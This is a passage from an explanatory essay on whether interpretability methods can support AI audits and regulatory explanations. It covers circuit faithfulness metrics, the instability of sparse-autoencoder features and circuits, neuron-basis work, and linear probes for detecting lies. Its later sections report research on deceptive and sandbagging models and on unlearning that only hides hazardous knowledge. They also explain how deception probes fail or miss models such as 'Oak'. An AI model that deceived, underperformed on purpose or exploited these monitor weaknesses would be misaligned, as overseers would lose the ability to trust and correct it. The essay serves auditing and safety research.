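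None of this applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists start dates of December 2027 for uses like hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards are also late. By October the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so they could still add a test for explanations to the others.

### The circuit that names the recipient

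GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John", which then copy "Mary" to the output.

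Wang and colleagues measured performance by the gap between the model's scores for the two names. The full model scored the correct name 3.56 points above the other on average, and scored it higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the name, the gap shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads began copying it instead. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour while leaving out parts of the model that would also produce it. They wrote three tests with this problem in mind.

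### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *M* be the full model, *S* the circuit, and *F*(*S*) the average score gap when everything outside *S* is knocked out. *S* \ *K* means the circuit without a group of parts *K*.

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*S*)| should be small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*S* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small for every group *K* of parts in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part *v* in the circuit, there should be a group *K* of other parts such that |*F*(*S* \ *K*) − *F*(*S* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*}))| is large.

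In the chemistry assistant, either unit A or unit B can trigger refusal, and nothing uses unit C. Say the assistant's refusal score is 4 if A or B is working and 0 if neither is.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap (want low) | Largest completeness gap (want low) | Minimality score of its least useful unit (want high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

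All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first fails completeness because, with A removed, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 4. The third fails minimality because removing C never changes the score. The minimality test needs the group *K* because removing A from the second circuit changes the score only once B is gone.

Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13 per cent of the full model's score of 3.56, so they reported that it achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance. It passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1 per cent. Completeness was harder to check because 26 heads form about 67 million possible groups. Random groups and whole families of heads gave small gaps. But when they used an algorithm to build *K* one part at a time, making the gap as large as it could, the gap reached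 3.09, nearly the full model's score.

A cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and some others had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but random knockouts were enough to show that it was incomplete. An auditor who compared the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have chosen the cruder one.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John did not increase the errors. They concede that these examples could have been found without the circuit. The result is still valuable evidence for an auditor because it concerns inputs unlike those they used to find the circuit.

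### Why the score depends on the ablation

The 87 per cent comes from one way of knocking out heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the method while keeping the circuit the same. Scores rose when they cut individual connections between heads instead of replacing whole heads. Scores fell when the replacement came from a single other sentence instead of an average, or when they knocked out heads at every position in the text. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

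The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking percentages. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100 per cent. Taking each sentence's percentage first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in the Pythia models. Some researchers select only a few of a component's outgoing connections for a circuit but leave all of them working when they test it. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

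This is partly because each kind of ablation removes different information. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences keeps that signal and removes only the information about which name it should be. Zeroing therefore tests for a circuit that both predicts that a name comes next and selects which one, while averaging tests only for the selection.

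Miller and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. In one of them, one connection was needed only for information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroyed that information, but substituting its value from another input changed nothing. Three search algorithms based on substitution had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three were perfect when graded against the circuit that substitution requires. An auditor can therefore get a definite answer if someone has stated which ablation the question assumes.

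*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful, with respect to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires that |*o* − *p*| ≤ ξ, where *p* is the change in output score that the explanation predicts for an intervention and *o* is the observed change. Validity requires that the model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, the kind of altered state that the intervention creates. Otherwise the result may reflect how the model handles an unfamiliar state rather than what the component normally does.

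For example, the report "A triggers refusal" meets the agreement condition for switching A on but not for switching A off, because B would still trigger refusal.

Validity is hard to satisfy. GPT-2's developers did not train it with averaged heads, so even Wang and colleagues' careful method would probably fail the condition. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trains models specifically to meet its definition of validity, and ordinary models unsurprisingly don't meet it. But any provider could state the interventions and the tolerance today, and a faithfulness score means little without them.

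### One analysis run 15,840 ways

Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the method of searching for the circuit
- the type of ablation
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations
- the metric that scores the circuit
- the threshold it has to reach
- the version of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines the sample of sentences

Every option came from a published implementation. The plan had 18,480 combinations of these options, or specifications, but one of the seven search methods crashed, which left 15,840. Of those, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the other 8,279 produced none.

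A fixed program then converted each circuit into a statement for the documentation. The main version states whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in its wording would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

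The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the numbers of specifications behind each statement, and *N* is their total, then

flip rate = 1 − [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)].

Mahale found that two specifications chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. With nine possible statements, this figure can't go much above 89 per cent. The most common statement, that the behaviour is distributed and mostly in early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of the specifications. The second most common, that it is sparse and mostly in late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

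A standards body might hope to fix this by prescribing some of the choices, so Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain.

| What is held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Scoring metric | 59.4% |
| Nothing, but the statement omits circuit size | 57.3% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
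| Circuit size, and the statement omits it | 27.1% |

Of the seven analysis choices, prescribing the metric reduces disagreement the most, but analysts would still disagree more often than not. Circuit size affects agreement far more, but in this study it was a result of the analysis, not one of the seven choices. Even after accounting for size, more than a quarter of pairs of analyses place the behaviour in different parts of the model.

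### The filing rule

Mahale proposes that a provider may file a statement only if the commonest statement accounts for a large enough share of the specifications. If π* is that share and α is the tolerance for disagreement, the rule is

π* ≥ 1 − α.

A tolerance of 5 per cent requires a share of 95 per cent. The loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20 per cent, requires a share of 80 per cent, but the observed share was only 41.1 per cent. Mahale also tried coarser and finer statements, and a version for people with a right to an explanation under Article 86. The most stable of these had only two possible statements and reached 72.9 per cent, still below the 80 per cent required.

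A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which settings are correct. The provider would list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, publish the program that generates the statements, and report how many specifications produce the same statement. The rule also needs to require the provider to file the most common statement.

If 80 per cent of specifications give the same statement, as the loosest version of the rule requires, two analysts who each choose a specification at random will still disagree 32 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on how the remaining 20 per cent is divided among other statements.

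The rule's weak point is that the provider chooses what the statement covers. "The system processes the words in the application" would reach 100 per cent agreement for any CV sorter, so the rule would also need to set a minimum for how informative a statement must be.

### How much the 73 per cent proves

Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and reported a prediction that failed. But this is one author's study of one task in one small, old model. A replication on Pythia-160m was planned but not yet run when Mahale published the results in August.

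The surviving specifications also overrepresent one metric, comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. Nearly all the specifications that used it yielded a circuit, while 78 per cent of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, yielded none. Comprehensiveness accounts for a quarter of the planned specifications but 52 per cent of the surviving ones. It also accounts for more than three quarters of the pairs behind the 59.4 per cent figure, so that figure mostly describes disagreement among analysts who use comprehensiveness.

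A more serious problem is that many of the circuits barely work. A third of the 7,561 have ten connections, and circuits of that size produce the right name about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A competent analyst might use any of Mahale's settings, but would surely not file a circuit that performs about as well as guessing. The flip rate among analysts who checked accuracy first is unknown.

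Size also explains some of the low overlap. Mahale measures overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the total number of distinct connections in the two. A circuit of ten connections therefore can't overlap by more than 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all ten. By Mahale's counts, about 18 per cent of all pairs combine these two sizes.

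On the other hand, the 27.5 per cent figure for circuits of equal size may be too low. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which pulls the average down. Without those two sizes, the average is about 45 per cent.

Mahale compared the circuits with random sets of connections, and at equal sizes the random sets disagreed more often, 42.3 per cent of the time. So the searches did find something about GPT-2. (Without the adjustment for size the random sets look more stable, at 67.7 per cent, which Mahale rightly treats as an artefact.)

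The rule for writing statements is the easiest part to dispute. Changing the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed moved the flip rate only between 70 and 77 per cent, so the result depends little on which boundaries Mahale chose. But Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic, and "distributed, mostly in early layers" barely describes it. "It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other" is much closer to what the annex requires. Two analysts who disagree about the layers could still both arrive at that description, though Mahale's study doesn't measure how often they would.

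### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues give the strongest reason to think the disagreement might be harmless. They had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and searched for circuits separately with rare words and with common ones. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model.

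The differences had little to do with word frequency. Connections selected for only one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own range. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most ranges were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within the same range also gave different circuits. To check the tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests detected a difference.

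If Mahale's circuits are alike in this way, the flip rate only measures which of several equivalent circuits the search happened to pick. Mahale tested this by comparing the sentences that each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong, on 60.3 per cent of sentences. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree on about 59.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses this as

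κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

which comes to 0.015, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the circuits work differently. Two circuits that both perform at chance will agree only by chance, which shows that neither works. The largest circuits are about 95 per cent accurate, so their kappa depends on whether a few errors coincide. Two circuits could follow the same steps and still fail on different sentences, because the ablation disturbs each differently. Unlike Mahale, Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between conditions, which tests more directly whether the computation is the same.

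The search method may also matter. Mahale used faster methods that estimate the importance of each connection separately. Bayat Makou and colleagues preferred a slower method that removes connections one by one, because in their larger models it recovered 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while a leading method of the faster kind recovered only 2 to 15 per cent at the same circuit size. Some of Mahale's circuits may therefore differ because the search didn't find working circuits.

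The statements are still flawed as documentation, whichever side is right. If the circuits perform the same computation, the layers they occupy are a detail of the search and don't belong in a description of the system's logic. If they perform different computations, a provider who files only one has left out the others.

### What a second analyst adds

A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model under one set of analysis choices, so it can't reveal whether the provider tried many others and kept the most flattering result. This matters to an auditor because the provider usually runs the analysis and has an interest in the outcome. Agreement across different sets of choices addresses that doubt. It also shows which parts of a statement depend on the model and which depend on the analyst's settings.

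But analysts can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in Mahale's analysis, so a circuit with 10,000 of them includes almost a third. All 2,067 specifications that gave a circuit of this size led to the same statement, so a provider who limited the analysis to such circuits would pass the filing rule with a share of 100 per cent. Random sets of 10,000 connections also all lead to a single statement, because they touch every attention head and every other component in the model, and the program can then produce no other.

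Analysts can also share a mistake, as everyone who fitted the probe to unit C in the chemistry assistant would.

An auditor should therefore apply the faithfulness test first, with the interventions and tolerance stated, and count agreement only among the explanations that pass. The analysts should also compare predictions as well as descriptions. If two analysts of GPT-2 name different heads but both predict that a second mention of Mary will make the model choose "John" more often, they agree on a prediction that the auditor can check by running the model.

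## Feature dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders

Mahale's specifications produced different circuits, but they all divided GPT-2 into the same parts, its attention heads and other components. Many researchers have doubted that a model's own components are the right parts to study, because a single neuron (one unit in the layers between the attention heads) often fires on unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activations. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for those directions. This introduces a new source of disagreement, because two analysts can get different parts.

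### Training a dictionary

Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activation *h* at one layer for every token. They then train a second, much simpler network on these recordings and leave the model itself unchanged. The encoder of this network computes a strength *z* for each feature in the dictionary and sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *w* by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation:

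*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant and *n* is the size of the dictionary, usually many times the number of dimensions in *h*. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss:

loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and the analyst chooses λ to set its weight.

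Suppose a two-dimensional activation equals (4, 3). Features pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it perfectly with strengths 4 and 3, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature pointing along (0.8, 0.6) also reconstructs it perfectly, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If this activation is common, training therefore tends to give it its own feature. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token.

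Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

The usual score for a dictionary is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) ÷ (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

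### The hope of a full inventory

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic showed that the method worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. Others fired on backdoors in code, deception or biological weapons.

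If a dictionary listed every concept in a model, an auditor could search it for dangerous ones and be sure that none was missing. Some researchers had hoped to use such a search to check that a model would never lie. Anthropic's safety case sketch relies on a weaker version of this hope in its use of features of high concern.

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them. They thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

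### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a model has a single set of features for autoencoders to find. They trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then compared two dictionaries by pairing their features to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it was paired with the same feature both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

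Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. A value of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce in a space of 512 dimensions, where two random directions have an average absolute similarity of only about 0.035.

By this standard, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, shared 30 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,000 features for a small Pythia model shared 42 per cent. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some unshared features had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in another dictionary fired on fragments of foreign words. An auditor therefore can't tell from a good description whether another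 analyst would have found the feature.

Overlap fell as dictionaries grew. This is awkward because a larger dictionary is the obvious way to find the missing boroughs.

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues reported more encouraging results from a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They used a looser criterion, counting a feature as reappearing if any feature in the other dictionary had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer. With much longer training, the unstable share levelled off at around 8 per cent.

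Removing a group of stable features worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and many responded to spelling fragments or punctuation.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written descriptions of the learned features could still score well. But few of the features were stable, so checking stability catches a failure that checking descriptions would miss.

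### Two attempts to improve stability

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to the loss. On a small Pythia model, the share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty left about 90 per cent of the dictionary dead. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have had much the same effect. A developer who reported only the 35 per cent would omit how few features survived, which is the fact most relevant to coverage.

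They also report that steering the model with a feature succeeded 13 per cent of the time with the penalty and 6 per cent without it. The 13 per cent figure leaves out the 115 of 300 sampled features for which they could not get a valid description. Counting those as failures lowers it to 8 per cent.

More data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. The table shows their results for two types of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "strictly shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

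| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strictly shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a developer who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving would have a dictionary in which most features didn't strictly match the reference. Some mismatch is to be expected, because two dictionaries trained on the full 500 million tokens would probably differ too. The choice of criterion matters more than the amount of data. At 5 million tokens, a developer could truthfully report either 67 or 2 per cent agreement for the same dictionary, depending on the criterion.

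Gerasimov and colleagues showed that a dictionary can be made stable across training runs with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. They pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. However, variance explained is not a good measure of what a dictionary has lost, so this result gives an auditor little reassurance.

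### What average reconstruction misses

Suppose a concept appears on a share *p* of tokens and accounts for a share *s* of the variance on those tokens. If the variance there is otherwise typical, a dictionary that misses the concept entirely loses

drop in variance explained ≈ *p* × *s*.

If a dictionary misses a concept that appears on one token in ten million and accounts for 10 per cent of the variance on those tokens, variance explained drops by one part in a hundred million. When Gerasimov and colleagues let 80 features be active per token instead of 64, variance explained rose by one percentage point, a million times as much. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, the same amount that 35 million such omissions could cause.

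Training also puts almost no pressure on the autoencoder to learn such a concept, because the concept would appear only about five times in 50 million tokens and probably not at all in 5 million.

For the same reason, the finding that unstable features matter little may not apply to very rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of unstable features on average text, where those features fired about once in 550 tokens, some 18,000 times as often as the concept in this example. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens would look unimportant in such a test even if it controlled everything the model did on that token.

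Templeton and colleagues took a more useful approach when they looked for features for the London boroughs. They took lists of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked which ones had a feature. A concept was more likely than not to have one if its frequency was at least about one divided by the number of live features. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept that appears once in ten million tokens had slightly better than even odds of having a feature. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, they would expect to need about a billion live features.

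An auditor of the chemistry assistant could do the same with a list of nerve agents and their ingredients, and report the share that have a feature. This would estimate coverage only for the concepts on the list. It would be much harder for an intention to plant a backdoor, because that has no single name whose frequency the auditor could count.

Having a feature for a concept is also not enough for monitoring. Templeton and colleagues checked that the concept was present when its feature fired strongly, but they had more difficulty measuring recall, or how often the feature fires when the concept is present. A missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because other features may specify it in combination. For example, they point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

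### Would a stable subspace be enough?

Gerasimov and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why some features fail to reappear in another run. They made artificial activations by adding known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions pointed anywhere in the space, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Different runs found similar planes but divided them into different features.

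GPT-2's unstable features may have a similar origin. They occupy fewer dimensions than the stable features, and the subspace they span in one run fits the unstable features of another run well. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

An auditor can use a stable subspace in place of a stable feature for some claims but not others. Suppose "nerve agent", "pesticide" and eighteen other chemical concepts share a plane in the chemistry assistant's activations. A monitor that measured activity anywhere in the plane would give the same results no matter who trained the dictionary. It might rarely miss a question about nerve agents, but it would also fire on every question about pesticides.

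Removing a subspace may be a better test of whether a model relies on some piece of information than removing a single feature. If researchers removed only one direction that represents "this is a test", a backup such as unit B could remain, but removing a subspace that contains both would remove the backup too. If the model still behaved well, that would be better evidence than the same result after removing one feature. If it behaved badly, the result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers would have removed other information as well.

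A subspace is of little use in an explanation filed with a regulator, who can't learn how the assistant works from a statement like "The assistant refuses because of something in this plane."

The subspaces in GPT-2 also have far more than two dimensions. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable features span 59 to 65 per cent as many dimensions as the activations, and the stable ones about 80 per cent. A subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions contains, on average, 60 per cent of the squared length of a random direction, so knowing that a dangerous concept lies somewhere in it narrows the search very little.

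### Back to individual neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the dictionary may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons provide as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the circuit that introduced many of them to superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped to find that circuit.

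A neuron's activation has a positive and a negative side, called poles. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

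*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in another Qwen model, switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95 per cent accurate when the comparison passages were random text.

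Neurons appeal to auditors mainly because everybody who has the same model has the same neurons. Two analysts who refer to neuron 2,760 in layer 28 mean the same thing, whatever seeds they used, but they could still disagree about what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, discusses this neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron pushes the model to write "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention John. If one analyst described the neuron by its inputs and another by its output, their reports would look unrelated.

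Neurons seem to mix concepts less when judged by their outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. The 95 per cent accuracy is less informative, because the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart. The description "fires on nerve agents" could pass that test even if the neuron fired on every pesticide. An auditor should ask for a comparison with text that almost fits the description.

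Coverage is also unresolved. A complete list of a model's neurons is not a complete list of its concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to it. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2 to 4 per cent of poles that nobody understands would number 40,000 to 80,000. The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is another average over ordinary text, so, like variance explained, it barely reflects rare events.

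inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss each time. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. An auditor of a larger model would therefore have more neurons to examine for each token, even if each one is easy to describe.

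testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but recalled that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions that researchers write and test on ordinary text may not hold there. Templeton and colleagues had raised the same concern about using features in a safety case.

In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also helped show how most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge, seem to hide it instead. This finding is a defeater for any claim that a model can't do something because its developer made it unlearn how. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers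 trained on labelled examples.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders. It worked on them for most of 2024, at first trying to improve scores such as reconstruction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little from this. The team then tried using the dictionaries for practical tasks and reported negative results in 2025. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods such as probes and steering vectors (directions computed from examples and added to the activations). Jedryszek and Crook cite a large study by Kantamneni and colleagues that also found no consistent advantage for probes built on dictionary features.

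The dictionaries worked well for generating hypotheses when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Features can meet a much lower standard for this use. If a feature found in only one dictionary leads an auditor to suspect that the chemistry assistant complies with requests in Welsh, the auditor can test the assistant in Welsh. It doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same feature.

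Nanda's team now chooses a long-term goal, picks a proxy task that researchers can measure today, and judges methods by how well they do on that task. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models to understand them fully, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

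This seems the right way to choose research projects, and it would have exposed the weakness of variance explained sooner. Nanda wants proxies that researchers believe are decent stand-ins for the real goal, but for a safety case, an auditor also needs to see the reason for that belief. For example, the probe on unit C would score best on the 3,000 long test requests but miss the first short one. To rely on a method's success at a proxy task, the developer has to explain why the method would also work on the cases that the proxy leaves out, and test it on some of them.

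## Probes that detect lies

A developer could run a probe that detects lies on every answer a model gives, and an auditor could run one while asking the model about its goals. Training such a probe is easy, but it is hard to find examples that are certainly lies and to know what to conclude when the probe doesn't flag an answer.

### Training and scoring

To train a linear probe, researchers collect transcripts and label each one as a lie or as honest. They run the model on every transcript and record its activation *h* at a chosen layer and token. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

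score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Training adjusts the weights and the constant *b* so that lies get high scores and honest answers get low ones. If *y* is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, the loss for one transcript is

loss = log(1 + e^(−*y* × score))

A lie that the probe scores at 3 adds 0.05 to the training loss, one scored at 0 adds 0.69, and one scored at −3 adds 3.05. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

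To use the probe as an alarm, the developer picks a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

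A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If a probe scores 1 per cent of honest transcripts, say all the detective stories, above every lie, and all other honest transcripts below every lie, its AUROC is 0.99. But an analyst working through a million transcripts from the highest score down would read about 10,000 detective stories before reaching the first lie.

### An early deception probe

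Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who had questioned Anthropic's sketch, published an influential deception probe with colleagues in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Each training example paired a factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers left out the last five tokens of the statement, so the activations came from text like "The blue whale is the", before the statement had become true or false. The probe therefore had to learn how the instruction changed the model's activations. It scored above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or underperformed on purpose.

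The recall figures were less reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and reported in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold differently from the published description. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code calibrated the threshold on the scores of individual tokens. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a role-playing test from 96 to 73 per cent and left the probe's weights and AUROC unchanged.

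### Labelling a lie

Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on the 2025 probe, and his Google DeepMind colleagues Smith and Nanda later argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody could yet validate a detector of strategic deception. They wrote that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and gave three reasons.

Some apparent deception may be a conditioned reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a habit and not modelling the owner's beliefs. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing the information it has about its audience and checking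 whether its behaviour adapts.

In the UK auditing game, deception probes missed a model called Oak. According to Cooney and colleagues, the researchers who ran the game acknowledged that their password-locked models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". There may therefore have been no deception for the probes to find, but an auditor would still have wanted to catch Oak.

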